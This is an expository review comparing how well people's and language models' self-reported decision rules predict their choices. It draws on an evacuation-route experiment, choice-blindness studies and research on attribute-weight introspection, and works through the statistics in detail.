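# Whether Self-Reported Decision Rules Predict Behaviour in People and in Language Models

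## Decision rules, self-reports and the argument from people to language models

In the study of decision making, a self-report is a person's own statement of the rule, considerations or habit behind a choice. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much these statements reveal. Researchers now ask the same about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they also explain their choices fluently when asked.

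Suppose a person leaving a building behind several others reaches two exits, A and B. Most of the people ahead go through A. The person does the same and later explains, "I followed the majority." A language model given a written description of the same scene outputs "A" and gives the same sentence as its reason. In each case, the explanation seems useful for predicting the next choice.

For a self-report to predict the next choice, it must identify a definite rule, such as following the majority of everyone who went before or only of the people the walker noticed. That rule, or one that gives the same answers, must have produced the first choice and must still apply the next time. The rule must also make a difference in the next scene. If nearly everybody takes exit A whatever the people ahead do, a forecast of "A" will usually be right even if the report is wrong. Predicting the model's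 next choice is further complicated because that choice may come in a new conversation that contains neither the first choice nor the explanation.

### Decision rules and how to infer them

A decision rule maps the available information to a choice. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define a heuristic as a decision rule that ignores part of that information. They add that a heuristic may be conscious or unconscious, so a person can use one without being able to name it.

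Suppose five people have gone ahead and have chosen, in order, A, A, A, A, B. Someone who follows the majority leans towards A. Someone who follows the most recent person leans towards B. A third heuristic uses the difference in numbers, so that a lead of three pulls harder than a lead of one. Sigalou, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making in a virtual pedestrian route choice*, write all three in one formula for the probability of choosing A:

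$$P_A = \frac{1}{1 + a\,s^{-I}}$$

Here $I$ is whatever the rule extracts from the sequence, $s$ is the strength of the tendency to follow others (above 1 for a follower), and $a$ covers everything else that pulls towards one exit. With $a = 1$ there is no such pull. Setting $s = 2$ for illustration gives quite different forecasts:

| Rule | What it uses | $I$ after A, A, A, A, B | Chance of choosing A |
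|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Which exit is ahead | 1 | 67% |
| Difference in numbers | How far it is ahead | 3 | 89% |
| Most recent | The last person's exit | −1 | 33% |

After the sequence B, A, A, however, $I$ equals 1 under every rule and all the forecasts are 67%, so we cannot tell from a choice at that point which rule a person used. All three rules discard information. A fuller rule would use the whole ordered sequence and allow for earlier walkers copying one another, but Sigalou and colleagues left it out because they thought it implausible that an observer would memorise and process so much.

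Researchers infer a rule from observed choices. For each candidate rule, they find the values of $a$ and $s$ that make those choices most probable (the maximum-likelihood fit), and then they compare the fits. A common measure is the Akaike information criterion, $2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $L$ is the maximised likelihood; lower is better. The three rules above have the same two parameters, so the rule with the lowest score is also the one with the highest likelihood.

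If seven people out of ten choose A after A, A, A, A, B, and $a$ stays at 1, the most-recent rule can produce that 70% only with $s$ below 1, which would mean that people avoid the exit the last person took. The majority rule produces 70% with $s$ at about 2.33, and the difference rule with $s$ at about 1.33. Telling these two rules apart requires a sequence with a different margin. With the same values of $s$, the majority rule still predicts 70% after A, A, B, but the difference rule predicts 57%.

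Even a rule that clearly fits best is only the best of those compared, and it may match the choices without describing how anyone made them. The 70% in the example could come from ten people who all lean moderately towards the majority, or equally from seven who always follow the majority and three who always follow the last person. When each person makes only one choice, the fitted rule describes the group and may not describe any of its members.

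### What a report describes, and when it comes

A report made before a choice is a forecast or a statement of intent. One made during the choice can describe what the person is attending to, and one made afterwards depends on memory or inference. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) treat this timing as one of the main influences on what a report can contain.

Reports also differ in content. "I took the exit most others took" states a rule. "The crowd counted about twice as much as the distance" states attribute weights, or how much each feature of an option counts in the choice. "I tend to go along with people" states a general tendency, which fits all three rules above and so gives little help where they conflict. Ericsson and Simon describe another problem with general statements. A person asked "How did you do these tasks?" after many trials may give an answer that sounds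 the same whether they recall a procedure they really used, generalise from a few trials they remember, redo some of the tasks in their head, or fall back on common ideas of how one ought to do them.

### Two views of human reports

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. On their account, people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories that most members of their culture share, rather than by remembering the process. For example, someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the other guests may have reached that answer by considering why anyone enjoys parties and then checking that none of their enemies had been there.

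In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Bellows added a comparison with outsiders. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen the file estimated the same influences from a short description of each fact. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' average reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the observers' estimates correlated .98. For liking,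 sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who knows the stimulus and the response in general terms.

That standard has held up better than the experiment. Each correlation uses group averages for only five facts, so it cannot show whether any one reader described her own judgment correctly. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that subjects had some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

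They expected reports to be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible rivals. "I followed the majority" fits these conditions well, because the crowd is in full view and following it in an evacuation is familiar behaviour. Their theory therefore predicts that many such reports will be correct even though people don't reach them by introspection. It also predicts that a walker who went to the right-hand exit because of a side bias would rarely say so.

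Nisbett and Wilson explained reports of weights in the same way. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can state, with some accuracy, how much each indicator counts in their judgments, but their training taught them what the weights should be. They proposed that researchers measure how much a report adds to what the same expert would have said before seeing any cases, or would say about a typical colleague.

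Ericsson and Simon based their account on a model of memory in which short-term memory holds the few items a person is attending to, and people can put those items into words. People cannot report steps that never pass through short-term memory. Someone adding 3 and 4, for example, can report the digits and the sum, but not how the sum came to mind. Practice makes more steps automatic, so people can report fewer of them. If a question asks about something the person never attended to, the person has to infer an answer, and errors arise from that inference.

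On this view, the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected result more from the questions than from people's lack of access to their thoughts. Some questions came too late, and others gave subjects enough background to answer without consulting memory. Many of the studies compared groups under different conditions, and subjects can't remember why they behaved differently from a group they were never in. When experimenters asked for a rule on each trial, the stated rules matched behaviour very closely. In one card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, subjects put the card where their stated rule implied on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, those subjects stated their rule before acting, so some of the agreement may come from people carrying out what they had just said.

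The two positions overlap more than their reputations suggest. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know what they are attending to, what they plan and what intermediate results they reach, which is much of what Ericsson and Simon thought people could report. A walker who counted heads can report the count. The remaining disagreement is about causal claims, such as whether the count settled the walker's choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same distinction, between reporting information and explaining a process, to explanations from language models.

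### How a language model chooses and explains

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it processes its context window, the text available to it at that point, including its own earlier answers. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If "A" is twice as probable as "B" at temperature 1, it is four times as probable at 0.5 and about 1.4 times as probable at 2. The same model can therefore pick different exits in the same scene, so even a perfectly accurate statement of its rule may predict only how often it will pick each one.

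Between processing the text and assigning the probabilities, the network computes large arrays of numbers called internal activations. If anything in the model corresponds to following the majority, it is in these activations. The model then generates its explanation through further rounds of the same computation, with the scene and the answer "A" now in the context window. It could produce a plausible reason from that text alone, as an observer could. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore require tests of introspection to establish privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input provides. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well.

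Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a looser standard. They count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. A model that correctly infers its temperature setting from the style of its own text meets this standard, although an outsider could draw the same inference from the same text. Such a report might still be useful to someone who only wants to predict choices, but it would add nothing to what a careful outsider could already work out.

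Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, changes the network itself, so it can change how a model chooses without any instruction in the context window. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) used it to give models particular attribute weights and found that they could report those weights accurately. Singh and colleagues think the study has strong controls against models inferring their answers from the input, but note that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring the choice as it happens.

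### The argument from people to models

The case for treating a model's stated rules like a person's runs as follows.

1. People's stated rules match their choices on average, with large errors for individuals.
2. They match because a report carries information about the speaker's own process.
3. A language model's description of itself stands in a similar relation to the model's choices.

Therefore a model's stated rules should also be informative on average and unreliable singly.

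The route experiment by Sigalou and colleagues directly supports the opening claim about people. Participants who reported following the majority took the majority's exit much more often than other participants did, though far from always. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared individuals' reports with the process revealed in their choices. They found substantial variation, but participants were often highly accurate, so "large errors" may overstate the inaccuracy for some kinds of choice.

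The explanation for the match is much less certain. A walker who has just taken exit A can notice that most people went the same way and give that as the reason. A walker who took exit B is unlikely to give that reason, so reports and choices would agree across the group even if nobody had any access to the process behind their own choice. Such reports could still fail to predict the next choice, so a report made beforehand, or a test on a new case, is stronger evidence than agreement with a past choice.

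The argument from people to language models depends on why people's self-reports succeed. If they succeed mainly because shared theories about human behaviour are roughly true of humans, a model that has learned those theories from human writing can repeat them fluently, but they will fit its choices only to the extent that it chooses as people do. In late 2024, for example, Comșa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They attribute the passage to imitation of human self-reports.

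The conclusion could still be true for reasons that have no close human parallel. Plunkett found that training models to explain their choices made the explanations more accurate, and that some of the improvement carried over to other decisions. Such training might enable a model to report its own decision rules accurately, whether or not people can.

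## What people said and chose in an evacuation-route experiment

Sigalou and colleagues collected both choices and an explanation from each participant, so we can compare what people said with what they did. In March 2025 they recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 18 people who had not given their sex or did not identify as male or female, judging that group too small to analyse, which left 382. About half of the participants gave a realistic age, and the median age among those was 27.

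The instructions asked participants to imagine leaving a building in an orderly way during an emergency. They were to wait while the people in front chose a path, and then choose quickly. The researchers picked this wording to gently encourage following. Each participant then watched a video of eleven identical computer-generated pedestrians, seen from behind, in a corridor with flashing lights. The pedestrians left one after another through the left exit (A) or the right exit (B). Neither exit had signs or other markings.

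The first nine pedestrians always chose in the same order: A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, A. The last two varied, which gave four sequences, and each participant saw one of them. After choosing an exit, the participant watched a second video with a different ending and chose again. After both choices, the researchers asked participants, in an open question, why they had chosen the path they did.

### Which rule fits the choices

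The researchers fitted the majority, difference and most-recent rules using the formula from the previous section. The table compares the first choices with each rule's best fit. The counts and fitted percentages were calculated from the published regression and parameter estimates.

| Last three pedestrians | All eleven (A–B) | Participants choosing A | Majority rule | Difference rule | Most-recent rule |
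|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 7–4 | 59 of 99 (60%) | 59% | 65% | 57% |
| A, A, B | 6–5 | 62 of 97 (64%) | 59% | 53% | 50% |
| A, B, A | 6–5 | 48 of 90 (53%) | 59% | 53% | 57% |
| A, B, B | 5–6 | 34 of 96 (35%) | 35% | 41% | 50% |
| **AIC (lower is better)** | | | 515.77 | 520.66 | 530.24 |

The majority rule fits best. The gaps in AIC mean that the observed choices are about 12 times as probable under the best-fitting majority rule as under the best-fitting difference rule, and about 1,400 times as probable as under the most-recent rule. The most-recent rule's AIC of 530.24 is slightly worse than the 529.6 that a model with no adjustable parameters would score by treating every choice as a fair coin toss.

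But people followed the majority only weakly. In the best fit, the strength of following, $s$, is 1.62, and $a$ is 1.12, which means a slight pull towards B (the published table gives the reciprocal of $a$, 0.89). With those values, a majority for A raises the chance of choosing A only to 59%. When seven pedestrians had taken A, including the last three, every rule favoured A, but only 60% of participants chose it, which is not significantly different from an even split at the 5% level.

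The fit also can't distinguish people who followed the majority of all eleven pedestrians from people who followed the majority of the last three. Sigalou and colleagues refitted the rules assuming that participants kept track of only the most recent pedestrians. The two majority rules have exactly the same AIC, because both majorities favour the same exit in every sequence.

The pattern also differed between men and women. After the ending A, B, A, the regression implies that 30 of 42 men took the majority's exit but only 18 of 48 women did. The researchers speculate that women may have been reluctant to follow pedestrians who looked male. They also suggest that frequent switching may have made the crowd seem less trustworthy. The difference may not recur, since there were several comparisons and fewer than 50 people in each of these groups. Still, it shows that the rule that fits best overall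 can fit a large part of the group poorly.

The second video gives more reason for caution. The ending A, A, B is the only one in which the majority and the last pedestrian point to different exits. Everyone saw it once, 97 people in the first video and the other 285 in the second. In the first video, 64% took the majority's exit, but in the second only 148 of 285 (52%) did. Over both videos, 55% sided with the majority against the last pedestrian. Sigalou and colleagues found no learning or habituation, but they tested whether the sequence in the first video affected the choice after the second. That test would not detect a change that affected everyone on the second viewing.

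Other evidence suggests that observers copy the last individual they see. Kadak and Miller (2020), in *Follow the straggler*, trained zebrafish to swim into one arm of a Y-shaped maze. They released four of these demonstrators about a second apart, followed by an untrained observer. Because demonstrators sometimes took the wrong arm, the researchers scored each trial by the sequence the observer had actually seen. They ran 257 trials with 80 observers. After three demonstrators chose A and the last chose B, only 5 of 28 observers chose A.

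Kadak and Miller compared five models. In the best-fitting one, an observer copies the last demonstrator about 83% of the time (AIC 234.12). The difference rule above, which uses only the difference in numbers, fit far worse (322.06). Two other, more complex models, which weigh each choice by what that fish could have seen beforehand, came much closer to the best fit (247.29 and 257.60). In those models, the last demonstrator's choice is informative because that fish has watched all the others, so copying it is a simple way to get nearly the same answer.

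People may have behaved differently from the fish because they are better at keeping track of a long sequence, or because eleven pedestrians who kept switching exits made the last one look like a poor guide. The fish also set off about a second after the final demonstrator, which Kadak and Miller think may have encouraged simple copying. Researchers can't ask a zebrafish which of these mattered, or whether it was copying the last fish at all, so they can only judge how well a model fits its behaviour. Sigalou and colleagues saw people's ability to explain themselves as a way around that limit.

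Wang, Gabbana and Toschi (2025), in *Avalanches of choice*, tracked about 100,000 passengers leaving trains at Eindhoven station, where they could take a direct path or a longer one around a kiosk. Passengers were more likely to take a path if the person just ahead had taken it, even after the researchers excluded people who seemed to be walking together. In their model, copying the person ahead was the only social influence needed to reproduce the main pattern, and following the majority added little.

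Some of that resemblance between neighbours may come from shared circumstances, such as where the train stopped, although the researchers compared passengers from similar door positions and at similar levels of crowding. The video also showed all eleven pedestrians, whereas on a platform the obvious person to follow is the one ahead. So someone could correctly report that they followed the majority in the video and still follow the person ahead at a station.

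### What people said

Sigalou and colleagues sorted the written explanations by hand into ten categories: majority, minority, most recent, first decision, balance, pattern, bias, random, unclear and missing. They then checked the categories with a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, whose output described them as sound.

Following the majority was the most common explanation, given by 149 of the 382 participants (39%), though the paper describes them as "most people". The main alternative was what the researchers called bias, which included gut feeling, intuition and the participant's dominant hand. Very few people said they had followed the most recent pedestrian, and some said they had deliberately done the opposite. A few said they had picked the minority's exit because it might be less congested.

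The explanations therefore agree with the fitted models at the group level: in both, following the majority ranks first and following the most recent choice ranks last. But many people might give the majority explanation whatever had guided them, as Nisbett and Wilson's theory would predict, because going along with the crowd is a familiar reason for choosing an exit and the instructions had just told participants to watch the people in front. The experiment had no observer control, such as a second group who watched the video and guessed how somebody else would explain a choice, so we don't know how much of the agreement outsiders' guesses could have produced.

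A better test is to compare the choices of people who gave the majority explanation with those of everyone else. In the first video, 116 of the 149 people who gave that explanation took the majority's exit (78%), compared with 115 of the 233 who gave any other explanation or none (49%). The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 38. The researchers' test gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, which means a gap this large would almost never occur if explanations and choices were unrelated.

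### How much the explanation helps with one person

The paper stops at these tests. The table below and the measures derived from it are this reference's own calculations from the published counts.

| | Took the majority's exit | Took the other exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they followed the majority | 116 | 33 | 149 |
| Gave another explanation or none | 115 | 118 | 233 |
| **Total** | 231 | 151 | 382 |

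For a table with two rows and two columns, the correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{116 \times 118 - 33 \times 115}{\sqrt{149 \times 233 \times 231 \times 151}} \approx 0.28$$

A value of 0 would mean that explanations and choices were unrelated, and 1 would mean that the explanation always identified the choice.

Suppose we have to guess whether each of the 382 participants took the majority's exit. Without their explanations, the best policy is to guess yes every time, which is right for 231 people (60.5%). With the explanations, we guess yes for those who reported following the majority and no for everyone else. This is right for 116 + 118 = 234 people (61.3%), three more than without the explanations.

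Even those three are doubtful, because they depend on a split of 118 to 115 among the people who gave other explanations. A new sample could easily reverse that split, and the best policy would then be to say yes for everyone and ignore the explanations.

Counting correct guesses does undersell the explanations somewhat. It gives no credit for becoming more confident in a guess we would have made anyway, and for someone who says "I followed the majority" it is reasonable to raise the estimate from 60% to 78%. One way to count that gain is to measure uncertainty in bits. If a fraction $p$ of people take the majority's exit, the uncertainty about one person's choice is

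$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a choice we can predict with certainty has 0. Before we read any explanations, the uncertainty about a participant's choice is 0.97 bits. It is 0.76 bits for people who reported following the majority and almost 1 bit for everyone else. The average over all participants is 0.91 bits, so the explanation removes about 0.06 of the original 0.97 bits. The squared error of a probability forecast falls by a similar proportion, about 8%.

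This result can have a tiny p-value and still be little help for prediction, because the p-value concerns whether the two groups differ at all and depends on the number of people as well as the size of the difference. With a tenth as many participants in the same proportions, the difference would no longer be statistically significant, and with ten times as many, the p-value would be far smaller still. In all three cases, the explanations would raise the share of correct guesses from 60.5% to 61.3%. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) describes the same problem on a larger scale in genetics, where studies of complex diseases have found many variants with a statistically significant link to a disease, but these have been disappointing for predicting who will get it.

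The calculation also groups together everyone who gave another explanation, although their explanations imply different choices. If someone correctly says they took the less crowded exit, the table shows only that they didn't follow the majority. Someone who followed the last pedestrian should have taken the majority's exit in three of the sequences and the other exit after A, A, B. Someone who favours the right-hand side should have taken B in all four. "At random" implies no particular exit. A mixture of such people could produce a figure near 49% even if they all described their rules correctly.

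The figure of 0.06 bits is a low estimate of what the explanations contain, because merging categories can only lose information. It would be fairer to work out which exit each explanation implied for the sequence that person saw. The result would still be uncertain, because several categories were small and one of the largest, bias, was vague.

### Rule first or choice first

The participants chose an exit first and explained their choice afterwards, whereas the calculation so far has run from explanation to choice. The same table can also be read in the order they followed. Of the 231 people who took the majority's exit, 116 (50%) said they had followed the majority, compared with 33 of the 151 (22%) who took the other exit.

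Suppose 149 people intended to follow the majority. Most did so, some miscounted or changed their minds, and all of them later reported their original intention. Suppose also that the other 233 chose in various ways that happened to split evenly. These assumptions would produce exactly the results in the table.

Suppose instead that nobody knows why they chose their exit, and that people give a reason afterwards that fits the choice they made. Half of those who went the same way as most of the pedestrians say "I followed the majority", and so do some who went the other way but misremember the crowd. These assumptions also reproduce the table exactly, with the same correlation of 0.28.

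*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) provides good evidence that people can supply reasons in this way. The experimenters showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out the switch at the time on only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Raters found explanations for the switched faces as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so those reasons can't have guided the original choice. Others fitted only the face the participant had chosen, so some trace of the original reasons could survive.

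Later work suggests that the participants were less oblivious than they seemed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran computerised versions with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened when the computer showed the wrong picture, whether or not the participant mentioned it. The researchers concluded that people often notice the switch but keep quiet, perhaps because they are reluctant to challenge the experimenter. This weakens the claim that people don't know what they chose. But they still gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which is enough to make the choice-first reading of the route experiment plausible. Nobody switched the exits in that experiment, so the face studies show only that explanations can arise this way.

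If the rule came first and people keep to it, those who reported following the majority should take the majority's exit again on their next choice about 78% of the time. If they only came up with the rule to explain a choice they had already made, they should take that exit no more often than anyone else.

The second video could have provided a small test of this, but the paper compares the explanations only with the first choice. The totals for the second video fit the idea of a stable rule a little poorly. Among the 285 people who saw the ending A, A, B second, 52% took the majority's exit. If 39% of them had reported following the majority and again did so 78% of the time, the others would have taken the majority's exit only about 35% of the time. That is possible, but participants who didn't report following the majority had split almost evenly the first time.

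One group of participants first saw the ending A, B, B, with a majority for B, and then A, A, B, with a majority for A. Anyone following the majority should have switched from B to A, while anyone following the last pedestrian, or simply favouring the right, should have chosen B both times. Comparing this group's explanations with whether they switched would be more informative than the original table. However, the researchers asked for explanations after both videos, so a participant who switched might have been explaining the second choice, and might have found the reason by looking back at the switch.

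### What one scored choice cannot show

The 78% figure comes from one scored choice by each of 149 people, and no analysis of these first choices alone can distinguish between two possibilities. Each person might follow the majority 78% of the time, in which case everybody's explanation is moderately useful. Or 83 people might always follow the majority while the other 66 choose at random, in which case some explanations are perfect and others worthless. If half of those 66 happened to choose the majority's exit, the result would also be 116 choices that matched the majority and 33 that didn't.

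It is also possible that all 149 tried to follow the majority and 33 of them miscounted. In three of the four sequences the majority was six to five, among identical figures who kept switching exits, and participants had to choose quickly. Miscounting a single pedestrian would reverse the majority. Someone who miscounted and took the exit they thought was more popular would have reported their rule accurately but still appear in the table as a failure. The researchers didn't ask participants which exit they thought most pedestrians had taken, so they couldn't separate mistakes about the crowd from mistakes about the rule.

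The successes are ambiguous too. For 285 of the 382 participants, the majority's exit in the first video was also the last pedestrian's exit, so choosing it fits "I followed the majority" and "I followed the person in front" equally well. Only the 97 people who saw A, A, B first had to choose between the two rules, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 116 successes came from that group.

More participants would narrow the confidence interval around 78% but wouldn't show whether a particular person's explanation is accurate. To test that, researchers need many choices from that person (or many runs of the same language model), including cases where the stated rule and other plausible rules lead to different exits.

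## How accurately individuals report the rule behind many choices

Morris and colleagues recorded 100 choices from each participant, enough to fit a rule to each person separately and compare it with that person's own account. They ran three studies with 300 people each, recruited through Prolific to match the US population in age, race and gender. In Studies 1A and 1B, participants chose between hypothetical homes to rent. In Study 2, they chose between real films and at the end had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

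Participants saw each choice as a table comparing two options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. They had to wait seven seconds before answering. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it later. The three studies had 237, 251 and 235 participants after the researchers excluded people who were inattentive or gave incoherent answers.

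### What participants had to report

A rule for choices like these consists of attribute weights and a method for using them to choose. The textbook method multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and adds the results. Morris and colleagues also considered three simpler heuristics: using a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and considering which option is better on each attribute but not by how much.

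Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75, quiet 0.30 and the kitchen 0.20. On a scale from 0 to 1, Home 1 scores 0.8 for size, 0.4 for quiet and 0.1 for the kitchen, while Home 2 scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

| Method | Home 1 | Home 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 0.74 | 0.82 | Home 2 |
| Size only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Home 1 |
| All three attributes equally | 1.30 | 2.10 | Home 2 |
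| Which home is better on each, with the original weights | 0.75 | 0.50 | Home 1 |

So two people can care about the same things to the same degree and still choose differently. Some of the heuristics can be combined, giving six possible methods, including the textbook one.

Each method gives the two options total values $V_1$ and $V_2$, and the model turns these into a probability:

$$P(\text{Home 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_1 - V_2)}}$$

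Here $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher total. At $\beta = 0$, the person is equally likely to pick either option. From each person's choices, the researchers estimated the weights and the probability that the person had used each method. When they tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose rules they knew, it identified the right heuristics in more than 80% of cases and recovered the weights almost perfectly.

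After the 100 choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had considered and picked the most important. For each heuristic, they read descriptions of someone who used it and someone who did not, and rated which was closer to what they had done. These questions were probably easier than the open question in the route experiment, because participants only had to recognise their method, not put it into words.

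### Better on weights than on methods

| | Homes (1A) | Homes (1B) | Films (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average error in a weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who reported the best-fitting method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

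Random guessing among the six methods would be right 17% of the time. A correlation and a percentage are not directly comparable, but Morris and colleagues also ran regressions that put both kinds of report on a common scale, where 0 means no relationship. The coefficients were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52 for weights, and 0.22, 0.25 and 0.27 for heuristics.

Part of the gap in the table comes from the scoring. Someone who slightly misjudges one weight still gets a high correlation, but a report of the method counts as correct only if all three answers about heuristics are right. If people had an independent 70% chance of being right about each heuristic, they would get all three right only 34% of the time.

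The questions also differ in what they ask people to remember. A renter who keeps looking at the size column has attended to size, and Ericsson and Simon's account implies that people can report what they attended to. But the renter may never have thought about finer details of the process, such as whether they registered how much bigger one home was or only that it was bigger.

Some misses could also be errors in the fitted method, particularly for people whose weights are nearly equal, but such errors probably don't explain most of them. Averaged over everyone, including those who reported the best-fitting method, the reported method was about half as probable, given the person's choices, as the best-fitting one. Among those who reported a different method, it was only about a sixth as probable, so most of them had named a method that fitted their choices clearly worse.

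One in six is also a low standard for comparison. Across the three studies, about 39% of participants reported the method that best fit their choices, and the textbook method best described 40%. Someone who assigned the textbook method to everybody would have been right about as often as the participants were about themselves. The reports were still somewhat informative, since people who had used a heuristic were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not. In the route experiment, too, explanations were clearly related to choices but barely improved on the best constant guess.

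### What the average says about one person

About half of the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the film study. For these people, the correlation depends almost entirely on whether they name the right attribute. For someone who used only size, it is 1 if they name only size and −0.125 if they name only the kitchen. Most named the right attribute, which raised the averages by only 0.04 or 0.05.

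The rule used by people who chose on a single attribute is the closest in these studies to "I followed the majority", because one piece of information settles the choice. But a person can know which attribute mattered without knowing that no other attribute did. Since only 35% or 36% of all participants in the home studies got the whole method right, at least roughly three in ten of the single-attribute users must have got some part of it wrong.

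People might also get a high correlation just by knowing which attributes they ignored. To check this, Morris and colleagues recalculated the correlation using only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes. The averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, so people also knew something about the relative importance of the attributes they had used, though less for films.

For any one person, a correlation over nine attributes is a very rough measure. Fisher's transformation, the usual way to approximate its uncertainty, has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, which is 0.41 for $n = 9$. The 95% interval is then about 0.29 to 0.96 for an observed correlation of 0.80, and about −0.15 to 0.90 for one of 0.57. These figures are only a guide, because weights that are mostly zero don't satisfy the approximation's assumptions very well. The average over more than 200 people can still be precise even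 though each person's score is not.

Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The method each person used, how well the model fitted and how well the person understood the questions together accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation. Reasoning ability, attention, experience with the kind of choice and people's ratings of their own insight into themselves did not predict accuracy once the researchers had corrected for the number of tests.

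There is no known way to identify people whose reports deserve more trust. It is also unclear how much people's accuracy really differs, because scores based on nine attributes would vary widely even if everyone had the same underlying accuracy. No trait could predict that part of the variation. Morris and colleagues suggest testing the same people twice to see how much of the difference persists.

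People reported their weights more accurately than specialists expected. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The average forecast for the weight correlation was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. But the average forecast for the share of people who would report the right method was 36%, almost exactly the actual share.

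### Whether an observer could have done as well

Participants might have reported their rules accurately without introspection, by looking back over their choices and inferring what they had cared about, or by relying on common knowledge of what renters want. Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with outside observers to detect this, but their observers had never seen the job applicant's file. Morris and colleagues gave their observers much more information.

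The researchers paired each new participant with one of the original deciders. The observer saw the same 100 tables and, after seven seconds on each, learned which option the decider had taken. The observer then had to click on that option, to go through the same motions as the decider. At the end, the observer answered the same questions the decider had, but about the decider's weights and methods. Observers, unlike deciders, earned a bonus for accuracy, so that a lack of effort would be less likely to explain a poor result. They scored both sets of reports against the same fitted model.

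The deciders did better than the observers. Their average weight correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Deciders were also 24% to 35% more likely to report the correct method, but the evidence for this is weaker (p-values of about 0.03 in both comparisons).

An observer who has watched someone choose 100 times can recover much of what that person would report about choosing homes, but less about choosing films, possibly because people agree more about what makes a good home. The observers also needed all those choices, while the person choosing can answer the questions in a few minutes. Asking is therefore useful for someone who only wants to know a person's weights, even if an observer could have inferred most of the answer.

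The deciders' advantage might come from private theories about themselves. Someone who has always hated small flats can report giving size a heavy weight without having noticed anything about their last 100 choices. Morris and colleagues argue that, if so, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have been more accurate, but they were not. Observers demographically similar to their decider should also have been more accurate, because they would share more of the decider's assumptions, but similarity explained only about 1% of the differences in observers' accuracy. The researchers add that comparing tables of nine attributes is not much like choosing a home, so memories of past choices may not have helped much.

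The point about demographics is the weaker part of this reply. Two people of the same age, race and gender can feel differently about small flats, and a private theory is by definition one that others may not share. Morris and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out private theories. They propose changing people's weights in a way that nobody would predict, for example with subtle visual cues, and then asking whether people can report the change, since old beliefs about themselves would not help them answer. Plunkett's experiments with language models are similar, but use fine-tuning to create the new weights.

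### When one choice affects the next

The choices between homes were independent of one another. Participants received no feedback, and the tables appeared in random order. In many other settings, people learn as they go or respond to what has just happened, so their rule may change.

In the weather prediction task, participants see one, two or three cards from a set of four and predict rain or sun. One card goes with rain about 80% of the time and another about 60%, and the other two favour sun to the same degrees. Participants have to learn these odds from feedback. Meeter, Radics and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic categorization*, reanalysed an experiment in which Gluck, Shohamy and Myers had given 30 students 200 trials. The students' share of best possible answers rose from near chance to about 80%.

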